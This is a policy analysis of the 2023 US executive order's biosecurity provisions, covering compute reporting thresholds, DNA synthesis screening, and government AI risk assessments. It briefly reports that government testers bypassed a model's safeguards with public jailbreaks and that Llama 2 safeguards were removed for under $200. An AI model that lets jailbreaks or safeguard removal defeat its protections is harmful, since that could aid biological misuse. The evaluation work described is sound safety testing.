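In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) called thresholds like these "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She complained that neither the US nor the EU had justified its choice of number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so it is hard to know where to set a threshold. The policies also did not fully specify how to count operations, leaving gaps that developers could exploit.

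Much of Hooker's evidence comes from small models that beat large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Better data and training methods can make up for size, and both keep improving, so models below a fixed threshold may become more capable every year.

The comparisons are weaker evidence against the order than they seem. They are based on parameter counts, whereas the order used the number of operations, which also depends on the amount of training data. Aya 23 is also newer than BLOOM, and nobody disputes that methods improve with time. Heim and Koessler reply that, with the methods available at any given time, a developer can't cut compute without making the model less capable. They accept that better algorithms will make a threshold less effective, but expect this to happen gradually enough for regulators to adjust it.

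A bigger problem is that a model can become more capable after the training run that the threshold measures. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later improvements can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They would still count only the main run, because developers fine-tune the same model many times. Hooker adds that letting a model compute more while it answers can greatly change the risk without adding to the training total.

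These objections have grown stronger since the order. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation assumed that progress comes mainly from ever larger initial training runs, and that recent events have undermined this assumption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to reproduce much of what a larger one can do. It also notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model.

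A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 81 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, which could overwhelm a small government office. Hooker proposes adjusting the threshold each year to the range of models that developers release, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. That would keep the number of reports manageable. But if every model becomes more capable, a threshold set relative to other models could exempt some that would have caused alarm a few years earlier.

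The main argument for basing the reporting threshold on compute is that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas it can't test what a model can do until the model exists. The government needs to hear about a model by the time training starts if it wants to know that the company is protecting it from theft during training. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a data-centre operator can check the figure without seeing the model's design.

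Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to make a model better at predicting data, which tends to make it more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, but none of these links is tight. They would use compute only to pick out models for a closer look, and would decide on safeguards after testing. The order used its thresholds in much the same way. This is a good defence of the thresholds for large chatbots, because a company with a harmless model lost only the time it spent on reports.

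This is a weaker defence of the biological threshold. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such a threshold made sense at all. Researchers had not established how the abilities of specialised biological tools grow with compute, and data quality seemed to matter more than it does for chatbots. Many laboratories could afford the training, so a regulator might have had far too many developers to deal with. Biohub says that larger versions of ESM3 solved harder protein-design problems, which is some evidence that size helps. But a model can be good at designing proteins without being dangerous. Evo 2's developers left pathogens that infect humans out of its main training data, and a count of operations does not reflect that choice.

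The biological threshold also missed some specialised models because they were too small. Epoch AI lists several leading ones, including Meta's ESM2-15B, as trained with around 10²² operations. Most of the biological models in its collection were free for anyone to download.

The lower threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, which excluded other models trained partly on such data. Galactica-120B, a language model trained partly on protein and genetic databases, used more than 10²³ operations, but most of its data was text, so the lower threshold probably didn't apply. On one reading of the order, a developer could even use 10²⁵ operations to train a general model on all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences without having to report it. Epoch AI warned that such a model might match or outperform the smaller biological models whose developers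 did have to report.

### The Defense Production Act

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which is meant to ensure that American industry can supply what national defence needs. The Commerce Department explained how AI related to that purpose when it proposed a permanent reporting rule in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

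The Act lets the president require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when they are necessary to carry out the Act. This power covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence, which the Act defines to include homeland security. Commerce argued that makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and security software already used AI and would eventually need the most capable models. It said the government therefore had to know who was building these models, and whether the models were reliable and secure against attack.

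The Commerce Department raised biological weapons near the end of its argument. It said the defence industry had to be ready for foreign adversaries or non-state actors who used AI to develop weapons. Officials could use companies' test results to decide whether to invest in countering a dangerous ability, or whether a model needed better protection against theft and misuse.

Opponents of the order objected that this stretched a law about military supply to cover AI safety. The objection is most persuasive for the biological provisions. They concern whether a chatbot might help a terrorist, which is a question about a product's danger to the public rather than about whether American companies can produce enough for the armed forces. Congress had not given any agency general authority over that risk. A duty to report every quarter, with no end date, also looks more like regulation than a study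 of an industry.

Commerce could reasonably answer that the Act mentions both reports and homeland security. It could also point to precedent. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said that the new duty built on the bureau's long history of surveying defence industries. Commerce would have had a much harder case if Biden had required approval before release, because it relied on a power to collect information. No court appears to have ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

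### The survey and the proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that carries out these surveys, sent out a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. The survey went to companies that the bureau believed were developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The bureau later described the survey as a pilot, and in September 2024 it proposed to make reporting a regular requirement.

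Under the proposal, a company would have to notify the bureau each quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it was carrying out or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then send questions about the model, its security and its red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The same rules would apply to owners of large computing clusters.

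Commerce expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies, all large technology firms, and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. Companies that failed to report could face civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's note *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. Neither the proposal nor the order required models to pass a test.

The proposed rule clarified who counted as a company. Its definition could include universities and research centres, and presumably organisations like the Arc Institute. But the rule would not have made any of them report a biological model of Evo 2's size, because it left out the lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences. In the Federal Register notice, Commerce said only that it would address those models in "a separate survey". It did not say when the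 survey would take place or what questions it would include.

This was an odd result for an order that treated biological weapons as an especially grave danger. Developers of chatbots above the general threshold would still have had to share their biological test results, but reporting on the specialised models, for which Biden had set a threshold a thousand times lower, would have been delayed.

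The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment, and Hinckley Allen expected a final rule within months. Commerce had not issued one by 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked the order, including its instruction to collect the reports.

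## What the order asked of DNA suppliers and research funders

The reporting rules for AI developers relied on identifying a risky model before anyone misused it. Section 4.4(b) of Biden's order covered a later step, when someone tries to turn a design into a molecule. A design harms no one until someone makes it, and a DNA supplier can check a customer's request before filling it. That check works the same way whether the customer used a closed chatbot, an open-weight design tool or a textbook.

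Soon after the order was issued, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, remarked that readers might be surprised to find rules on DNA in an order about AI. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text, explains the connection briefly, stating that the risk of misuse of synthetic nucleic acids "could be substantially increased by AI's capabilities in this area", but gives no estimate of the increase. In the rules that the order called for, the White House science office, OSTP (2024), described nucleic acids as a "critical control point" for all the life sciences.

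However, ordering DNA is only an early step towards a weapon. If tacit knowledge is a bigger barrier than getting the DNA, screening matters mainly for customers who already have the training to use what they buy.

### Two decades of voluntary screening

American DNA companies started screening orders without government instruction. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech tried software that compared orders with sequences from the agents on the federal select agent list. The software did not send customers' sequences to an outside database, which protected trade secrets, and staff followed up any match. According to a history of American screening policy that Epstein and colleagues published in June 2026, companies screened partly because they hoped to ensure that any later government rules would be sensible.

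Screening by DNA suppliers was patchy. In June 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* had a short fragment of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, delivered to a house in London. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended compulsory common screening standards. It also recommended that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that met them. Officials preferred voluntary guidelines, which were easier to update than a law and needed no new regulator. The 2023 executive order included the board's recommendation on federally funded research 17 years after the board made it.

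In 2009 the companies were arguing about how much screening to pay for. A group of German firms was finishing a code of conduct under which a human expert would judge the closest matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic comparison with a list of worrying sequences, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. They dropped the proposal within months after criticism. That November the same two companies and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its members agreed to compare every order with reference databases, to have an expert review possible matches to a pathogen or toxin, and to check their customers.

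The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the first federal guidance for DNA suppliers in October 2010. It covered only double-stranded DNA, the usual form of a gene-length order. HHS asked suppliers to follow up if the closest known match to part of an order came from an agent on the select agent list or, for foreign orders, on the Commerce Department's export control list. Some commenters wanted a government database of dangerous sequences from other organisms. HHS declined because nobody had objective criteria for compiling one. A National Academies study had just concluded that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease.

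The guidance was voluntary, even for laboratories with federal grants. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, found that most suppliers were following it anyway. The institute also pointed out that federal grantees and contractors were a very large share of American customers, so requiring them to buy only from suppliers that followed the guidance would give companies a strong reason to comply.

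HHS published a much broader version of its guidance on 13 October 2023, 17 days before Biden signed his order. The *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) added RNA and single-stranded DNA, and made recommendations to resellers, laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesizers. HHS now argued that the official lists did not cover all dangerous sequences, and recommended that suppliers, as soon as practical, also flag sequences from unlisted organisms if the sequences were known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Most commercial suppliers had by then committed to screening through the IGSC, according to CSET, but no federal rule required it.

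### The four instructions in section 4.4(b)

Biden addressed his instructions to federal agencies and left them to influence the suppliers.

1. OSTP had 180 days to write a framework encouraging suppliers to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. The framework was to include criteria for identifying risky sequences as knowledge changed, methods for checking how well screening worked, and a process for reporting suspicious activity.
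2. NIST had the same 180 days to start working with industry on technical specifications, on the secure management of sequence databases, and on ways to assess whether a supplier met the standard.
3. Every agency that funds life-sciences research had a further 180 days, counted from the publication of the framework, to add a condition to its funding. Recipients would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that followed the framework.
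4. The Department of Homeland Security had those same further 180 days to design stress tests of suppliers' screening. After that it was to report any results to the White House every year, with recommendations.

The design was sensible. OSTP would write the rules, NIST would work out how to measure compliance, grant-holders would give suppliers a reason to comply, and Homeland Security would find out whether the screening worked. The timetable was less sensible. NIST had a start date for its work but no deadline, and CSET asked how industry's advice could shape a framework that was due at the same time as the consultation. The order also let funders accept a supplier's own statement as proof of compliance, so the purchasing condition could take effect before anyone could test suppliers' claims.

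### The framework of April 2024

OSTP published its framework on Monday 29 April 2024, the first working day after its deadline. It defined a supplier, or "provider", as any organisation that makes and distributes synthetic nucleic acids as a service. This included biofoundries, contract research organisations and cloud laboratories, which customers operate remotely through software. A scientist who made DNA for a colleague on a joint project was not a provider. Suppliers that sold through a reseller were responsible for ensuring that the reseller also followed the framework.

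To comply, a supplier had to screen sequences and customers, report suspicious orders, keep records, protect its data, and declare, either publicly or to its customers and their funders, that it was doing all this.

The framework began with the older and narrower definition of a sequence of concern, which depended on the select agent and export control lists. Suppliers were to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides in an order, and a match did not count if an unregulated organism had the same sequence. From 13 October 2026, three years after the HHS guidance, suppliers were to check stretches of 50 nucleotides, consider a customer's orders together, and try to cover harmful sequences from organisms outside the lists. Checking shorter stretches makes a dangerous sequence harder to miss but produces more false alarms, because they are more likely to resemble something harmless.

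When a customer ordered a sequence of concern, the supplier had to confirm that the customer belonged to a legitimate institution and had a legitimate need for the material. It also had to ask whether the customer would pass the material on. HHS had listed evidence that could help, such as a publication record, a grant number or the name of the institution's biosafety officer.

**Reporting and records.** Suppliers were to decide in advance when they would refuse an order, and to report suspicious orders to the authorities, including the FBI where appropriate. Each of the FBI's 56 field offices has a weapons of mass destruction coordinator. Suppliers had to keep screening records for at least three years, including their reasons for accepting a customer whose order had been flagged. The 2010 guidance had recommended eight years, and the IGSC still required its members to keep sequence-screening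 results for that long.

Manufacturers of benchtop DNA synthesis machines had to check every buyer, track machines that changed hands, and sell the machines' special chemicals only to legitimate users. From October 2026, the machines themselves were to screen each sequence before making it. The framework's screening requirement addressed a problem that commenters had raised with HHS two years earlier, that a manufacturer has little control over a machine once it is in somebody else's laboratory.

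OSTP revised the framework in September 2024. According to OSTP, suppliers now had to check the identity of every customer, including those whose orders raised no concern. The revision also let suppliers skip the legitimacy check for listed sequences that pose no known risk. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* gives the example of genes for routine functions in bacteria and fungi, and explains that the exemption did not cover regulated viruses. Epstein and colleagues consider the exemption a significant break with earlier federal guidance, which had covered every sequence found only in a listed agent. The exemption spared suppliers some pointless investigations but required them to make the kind of judgement about a gene's function that HHS had avoided in 2010.

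The declaration also became more formal. A person with authority to answer for the company had to sign it, and the company had to renew it by 1 January each year and tell federally funded customers and their funders within 72 hours if it stopped complying. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* is one such public statement. The Johns Hopkins centre kept a list of companies that had made one, so that researchers could find a supplier they were allowed to use.

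### What took effect before the revision

Two large funders are known to have added the condition. The Department of Energy acted on 22 November 2024 and gave its officials 30 days to implement the condition. Its *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) required recipients of new life-sciences awards to buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that had declared their compliance, and to pass the same condition on to any partner they paid from the award. The department issued parallel instructions for its contracts, and Brookhaven National Laboratory's contract terms include such a clause.

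The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which distributes most federal money for life-sciences research, started its purchasing requirements on 26 April 2025, at the end of a grace period that OSTP had added the previous September. From that date, according to NIH's *Public Health Security*, researchers could spend NIH funds on synthetic nucleic acids only at suppliers that followed the 2024 framework "or successor frameworks", and had to keep documents showing that their suppliers did so.

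By then Trump had revoked Biden's order. This removed the instruction to agencies, but they had imposed their conditions under their own legal powers, and NIH went ahead three months later. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the NIH condition began, a new order from Trump put the framework itself under revision. NIH and Energy Department documents show that the funding requirement did come into force, at least on paper, although Epstein and colleagues write as though it never did. They also describe the new order as rescinding the framework, but the notice from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, says only that agencies "will revise or replace" it, and the Johns Hopkins centre found no explicit rescission in the order.

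Researchers were confused, and some told Epstein and colleagues that they thought the 2023 HHS guidance had also lapsed, because the framework had replaced it. No revised or replacement framework had appeared by June 2026, when their history came out.

The technical work was less advanced. NIST paid the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a nonprofit group of researchers and companies, to hold six online workshops and a two-day meeting with suppliers and others between April and September 2024. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) includes NIST's draft guide to how a supplier could back up its declaration. NIST had also developed a set of test sequences for an independent body to use when checking a supplier's screening. But when Trump revoked the order, NIST had not issued final versions of the materials that section 4.4(b) called for.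 Homeland Security had not produced its method for stress tests, so it had no results to report.

### Buyers without federal money

The purchasing condition did not apply to anyone who used only private money. CSET thought it would cover most biological research, but noted that it would not affect a lone attacker without a federal grant, and that universal screening would need a law. Such a rule also would not have covered a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which paid for its own work.

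Epstein and colleagues describe critics who go further and consider screening requirements "largely performative". These critics argue that laboratories with NIH grants already work under institutional oversight, so the government was adding checks where they were least needed.

The best reply is that the condition was a way of influencing suppliers. A company that wants federally funded customers has to build a screening system, and then has little reason to run a weaker process for everyone else. Epstein and colleagues expect that a requirement from NIH alone would bring almost all companies up to its standard. Foreign suppliers have a reason to comply too. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) estimates the American share of worldwide synthetic DNA purchases at roughly 30–40%. It also notes that BGI, one of China's largest suppliers, has joined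 the IGSC and declared that it screens.

This reply is plausible, but it depends on the companies' choices. The framework asked for its six actions only on purchases made with federal life-sciences money, so a supplier that declared compliance made no commitment about other orders. According to Mehta and Hopkins, pharmaceutical companies are among the main buyers of synthetic DNA, so a supplier could do without federally funded customers and still have a good deal of business. The rule was also unclear for laboratories with both federal and other funding. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* advised them to place all their orders with suppliers that had declared compliance, for simplicity as well as security.

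### Declarations that nobody checked

Biden's order had asked for "verifiable" screening, but the framework accepted a signed statement. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised this reliance on suppliers' word in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (July 2025). It wanted outside assessors to test how screening performs "under pressure", and a law to make the safeguards permanent.

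EBRC found the more basic problem that suppliers had no way to measure how well their screening worked, so even a conscientious company could not be sure its declaration was true. In a 2024 survey based on interviews with 18 companies, Kane and Parker found that the sensitivity of screening varied between companies, and they blamed the lack of standard oversight.

In an outside test in 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt placed orders that they thought should have raised concern, and 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to fill them. Twelve of the companies belonged to the IGSC, which called the exercise misleading. It said that its members had screened correctly and that the suppliers knew the orders came from people linked to prominent laboratories at MIT.

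If so, the consortium has a point, because the framework allowed a supplier to sell a sequence of concern to a legitimate scientist. A sale to a well-known laboratory does not show whether the supplier would sell to a stranger. But the consortium could speak only for its own members, who were a minority of the companies in the test. The dispute is a good argument for the stress tests that Homeland Security was supposed to design, with agreed rules about what counts as a failure.

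OSTP said it would explore independent audits. Mehta and Hopkins favour outside assessment but warn against requiring it before there are validated ways to measure screening, because suppliers would be paying for paperwork with little security value. That is a reasonable argument for starting with declarations in 2024, though it would have been weaker by October 2026, when the framework's stricter rules were due.

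### Incomplete lists

A list of regulated organisms is an imperfect guide to which sequences are dangerous. EBRC points out that many sequences unique to listed agents are harmless, while some harmful ones come from unlisted organisms. A supplier relying on the lists will therefore investigate some harmless orders and miss some worrying ones. CSET raised the same problem soon after Biden signed the executive order.

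AI makes it harder to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. A biological design tool can generate a protein that works like a known one but has a rather different sequence, and software that looks for similarity may miss it. This was one of the main reasons the AI order covered DNA screening, but the framework's first phase still relied on similarity to listed agents. Researchers have since tested screening software against AI-designed sequences and improved it.

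EBRC and HHS both favoured moving towards screening by function, meaning what a sequence does and whether that could cause harm. It is hard to decide who should make that judgement and on what evidence. Suppliers have wanted a shared government database since at least 2020, when many of them and other commenters told HHS it would make screening cheaper and more consistent. But participants in EBRC's workshops disagreed about who should run one and how widely to share it, since a well-organised catalogue of dangerous sequences could be misused. The old lists are crude, but they are public and have a legal basis, and a supplier can apply them without deciding for itself which genes are dangerous.

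### Who pays for screening

The cost of making DNA has fallen steeply, unlike the cost of expert time. Companies told HHS in 2020 that screening had become a much larger share of their total costs, mainly because trained staff have to follow up on matches. A supplier that does not screen avoids this expense and can charge less.

The framework rewarded suppliers for screening orders, because only those that did could sell to federally funded researchers. It did not pay for the screening, however. This was harder on small suppliers, whose screening was still inconsistent in 2024, according to Mehta and Hopkins. They warn that regulation could favour large companies, which can spread the cost over many more orders.

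Free screening software was already available. SecureDNA, a project begun at MIT in 2019, offers a tool designed to screen automatically with few false alarms, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science provides another. These tools reduce the cost of comparing sequences, but someone still has to find out whether a customer who places a worrying order is legitimate. Mehta and Hopkins hope a larger market for outside screening services, with public standards from NIST, would spare small suppliers from building their own systems.

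Several of the larger companies wanted binding rules. Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks, for example, endorsed bills in line with the framework. They have a commercial interest in such rules as well as a security one. Unlike a condition on federal grants, a law that applied to every sale would stop competitors from saving money by not screening.

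## The assessments and tests the order set in motion

The reporting duty and the screening framework both rested on a judgement that AI was making biological weapons easier to build, but in October 2023 nobody had published a measurement of how much easier. Biden's order also required federal agencies to find out by assessing the danger, building tests for AI models and checking what the government's own data might reveal. Most of the deadlines fell between April and July 2024.

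### The Homeland Security report

Section 4.4(a)(i) gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN weapons. The White House's text also required the department to identify the risky types of model and recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" them. DHS (2024) announced on 29 April that it had submitted its report to Biden. The full 24-page report became public on 21 June, according to MeriTalk.

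The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report and focused on chemical and biological weapons. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told Scott Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that it chose this focus because AI was further along in chemistry and biology than in the nuclear field, and some models already contained chemical and biological formulas. The Department of Energy was also preparing a separate, classified report on nuclear and radiological threats.

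Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes officials warning of attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks". The officials thought public AI tools could help malicious people find information about making and delivering chemical and biological weapons. But Axios' *DHS* (2024) reports that officials also found that some then-current chemical and biological models failed often, produced false information or relied on doubtful data. They expected accuracy to improve with further development.

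Getting into a laboratory was still an obstacle. The officials worried that cloud laboratories might let someone produce parts of a weapon remotely and perhaps anonymously, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). OSTP's screening framework covered cloud laboratories that supply DNA, but only for purchases made with federal research money.

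The report's main warning about regulation was that AI could make existing weaknesses more serious. Officials cited "known limitations" in American rules on biological and chemical security, and in their enforcement. Together with wider use of AI, these limitations could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether intended or not. Officials also pointed out that the country had no overarching legal framework for overseeing AI research, and that responsibility was spread across agencies that did not always share information. Callahan told Nover it would be "great" to have the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a lapsed set of security rules for chemical plants, back in force.

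Many of the recommendations concerned data and access. Officials wanted criteria for keeping some sensitive information, such as sequences linked to toxicity or to an organism's ability to cause disease, out of public databases that AI could train on. They also proposed stricter access to high-risk design tools, more oversight of remote laboratories and "granular release practices" for source code and model weights. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* adds that laboratories could each appoint an official to guard the "digital-to-physical frontier", where a digital design is made into a physical substance.

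For chatbots, the department proposed standard sets of test questions, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". It also wanted a common framework for outside red-teaming before release and for reporting hazards afterwards. The government would train red-teamers on CBRN threats if they passed a background check or held a security clearance. These proposals addressed a problem Callahan described to FedScoop, that the leading developers had promised to test for these dangers but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

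Another proposal was a "safe harbor" for people who report a problem, including scientists who have accidentally created a new threat. Callahan thought protecting them from prosecution might need regulation. Otherwise, she preferred to use existing law on export controls, technology transfer and intellectual property, along with the companies' voluntary commitments, and her office was not asking for new powers "in the first instance".

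The recommendations were a modest response to a request for ways to regulate or oversee AI models, especially from officials who had just described gaps in the law. But they fit the evidence at the time. In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a trial comparing people who used a chatbot and the internet with people who used only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant advantage for the chatbot group. Callahan said that a closer look at AI had left her "more sanguine", because the technology was young, developers were cooperative and physically making a weapon was still hard. None of the recommendations was binding, and the department told Nextgov that it would explore how to carry them out through existing coordination groups.

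### Open-weight models and the test of marginal risk

Callahan's office said little about open-weight models. She told Nover that she cared more about what data went into a model than about how its developer released it. The order had given the question of release to the Commerce Department in section 4.6, with a deadline of 26 July 2024. NTIA, part of that department, asked for public comments in February, received 332, and released its conclusions on 30 July (NTIA, 2024).

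NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) advised the government not to restrict open-weight models for the time being. It should instead monitor them and keep the option of restricting some later. The reasoning depended on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what other technologies already pose. In the report's *Background* chapter, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

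1. The risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones. If a closed chatbot gives the same dangerous advice just as readily, openness has added nothing.
2. The risk is greater than that from other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models.
3. The risk comes from future open-weight models, over and above those that people can already download.

The same three conditions applied to benefits. The second is the comparison with the internet that 1a3orn had found missing from the policy papers of 2023. The third is there because a new restriction does little about copies already on people's computers. Most commenters who discussed the approach supported it, including Meta, which releases open-weight models, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which is worried about such models.

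NTIA applied the test to CBRN weapons in its *Public Safety* chapter. The agency wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift on these tasks compared with information on the internet. That claim is stronger than the surrounding evidence supports. Its only footnote mentions a possible counterexample, AlphaFold, and elsewhere in the chapter NTIA calls the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines "unclear".

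The case for restricting open weights starts with the permanence of a release. People can also remove a model's built-in safeguards, and NTIA cites research in which doing this to one of Meta's Llama 2 models cost less than $200. The agency also admits that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction "might arise only after" someone had released the dangerous model. On this view, a government that waits for proof will usually act too late.

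Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may not solve the problem. NTIA quotes the Johns Hopkins centre, which said the developer's choice of data for Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, was "far from final". Less than a month after Evo's release, somebody had further trained it on data about the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. These viruses are not known to cause disease, and gene therapy relies on them, so nobody had made anything dangerous.

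Opponents could argue that restricting open weights would do certain harm for an uncertain benefit. University researchers and small companies rely on open weights, including for research on AI safety, and outsiders can audit an open model far more thoroughly than a closed one. If other countries kept releasing models, a US restriction would burden American developers and leave much of the risk in place. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. Knowing how to design a biological weapon also may not be the main obstacle to making one. NTIA added that a ban would prevent some of the research needed to find out whether it was justified.

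NTIA's advice seems right for the chatbots of mid-2024. Nobody had shown that they gave a beginner much more than the internet did, and a restriction would have been hard to enforce abroad. The advice is less convincing for biological design tools. It makes sense to compare a chatbot that explains published science with a search engine, but NTIA itself observed that design tools can create *new* information, and no web search will return a protein that nobody has designed before. The agency accepted that capable design tools of any size deserved attention, including those with only hundreds of millions of parameters, far fewer than the order's definition required. It also acknowledged that restrictions aimed at particular classes of model would have fewer drawbacks than broad ones.

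The third condition can miss a risk that grows in small steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials would block any model that raised a beginner's chance of success from 1% to 5%. If each new open-weight model adds half a percentage point to the last, the chance reaches 5% after eight releases, and no single release looks alarming. NTIA partly guarded against this by warning that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another, and by recommending that the government set risk thresholds in advance. If someone were measuring the risk, fixed thresholds would catch a slow rise.

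NTIA planned to collect evidence, evaluate it and then act. Because open models tend to catch up with closed ones, officials could test the best closed models to see which capabilities would soon be available to download. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to track its length. It also conceded that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks. Monitoring is a real alternative to restriction only if officials can detect a danger before open models catch up.

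### The AI Safety Institute's agreements and tests

NIST's new AI Safety Institute was the body best placed to test closed models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the agreements the institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, unlike the quarterly reports that Commerce proposed to require a few weeks later.

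The first published results were for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the institute tested with its British counterpart. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. In biology, the American testers gave the model multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. The model did about as well as similar models and, on most question sets, significantly worse than human experts.

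When the testers gave the model bioinformatics tools, which are programs for analysing biological data, its scores rose, at times above the experts' scores. This is probably the most useful result, because it suggests that testing a chatbot by itself can understate what a user with ordinary scientific software could get from it. The testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks and got past the safeguards in most cases. They cautioned that a company may have other defences against misuse.

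NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed in December, with help on the biological questions from experts at NIH and Homeland Security. The results were similar. The model performed about as well as the best comparison models, and it improved with specialist tools, particularly on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The version tested had trouble using software tools, a problem the institutes partly fixed, so a better-tuned version might have scored higher.

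Neither exercise measured uplift, which under NTIA's test required comparing people who had the model with people who had only the internet. The testers instead compared models with other models and, for Claude, with experts. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. They gave the companies their results before release, but the public saw the Claude results four weeks after the model came out and the o1 results 13 days after. The British institute did not publish its biological findings. Still, government scientists had examined two leading models before the public could use them, even though no agency had the power to require it.

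The testing relationship continued after the order ended. OpenAI later described more than a year of evaluations with the institute's successor, including chemical and biological ones, and joint red-teaming of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

### Guidance that stayed in draft

Section 4.1(a) gave NIST until 26 July 2024 to write the red-teaming guidelines for the reports companies had to file and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous abilities. It named biosecurity as one of two priorities for the benchmarks. That month NIST released the first public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).

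A second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) came out on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. According to the Federal Register notice, it had a new appendix applying the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse. NIST (2025) invited comments until 15 March, so while the order was in force, developers who wanted to know what a good biological test looked like had only the draft appendix to work from.

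### Energy Department tools and federal data

Section 4.1(b) required the Energy Department to develop ways of testing whether AI models could produce outputs that amounted to nuclear, chemical or biological threats, among others, and to develop guardrails against those outputs. The tools had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of current abilities, which was sensible because a test based on the latest chatbot quickly goes out of date. The department's plan for this work was due by 26 July 2024, and the order required the department to carry it out only as far as its budget allowed. NTIA describes one initiative, called FASST, under which the department planned to use its supercomputers to study large models and assess their risks.

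Section 4.7 dealt with the government's own data. Federal law encourages agencies to publish their data in a form computers can read, which also makes it convenient for training AI. The order raised the possibility that a data set that is harmless alone could become a security risk when combined with others. The Chief Data Officer Council, made up of the officials responsible for each agency's data, had 270 days to write initial guidelines for security reviews. Agencies then had 180 days to review everything in their data inventories and deal with the most serious CBRN risks.

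If the council finished on its last permitted day, the agencies' reviews were due on 22 January 2025, two days after the order ended. The reviews could affect future releases but not data that developers had already copied. As Callahan had told Nover, some models had already been trained on public information about biology and chemistry.

### The national security memorandum

Section 4.8 called for a proposed national security memorandum on AI by 26 July 2024, and Biden signed the final version on 24 October. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing and gave it 180 days to seek to test at least two leading models before their release. The tests were to cover chemical as well as biological weapons. The institute had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released two days before Biden signed.

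The memorandum also went further than the order on secret testing. It directed the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute to plan classified evaluations of whether models could contribute to deliberate chemical or biological attacks, and the Energy Department to set up a pilot project for them. Secrecy is useful in this field because a good test question can reveal what officials are worried about. But it also makes the results harder for outsiders to judge, which was already a complaint about the companies' private briefings in 2023.

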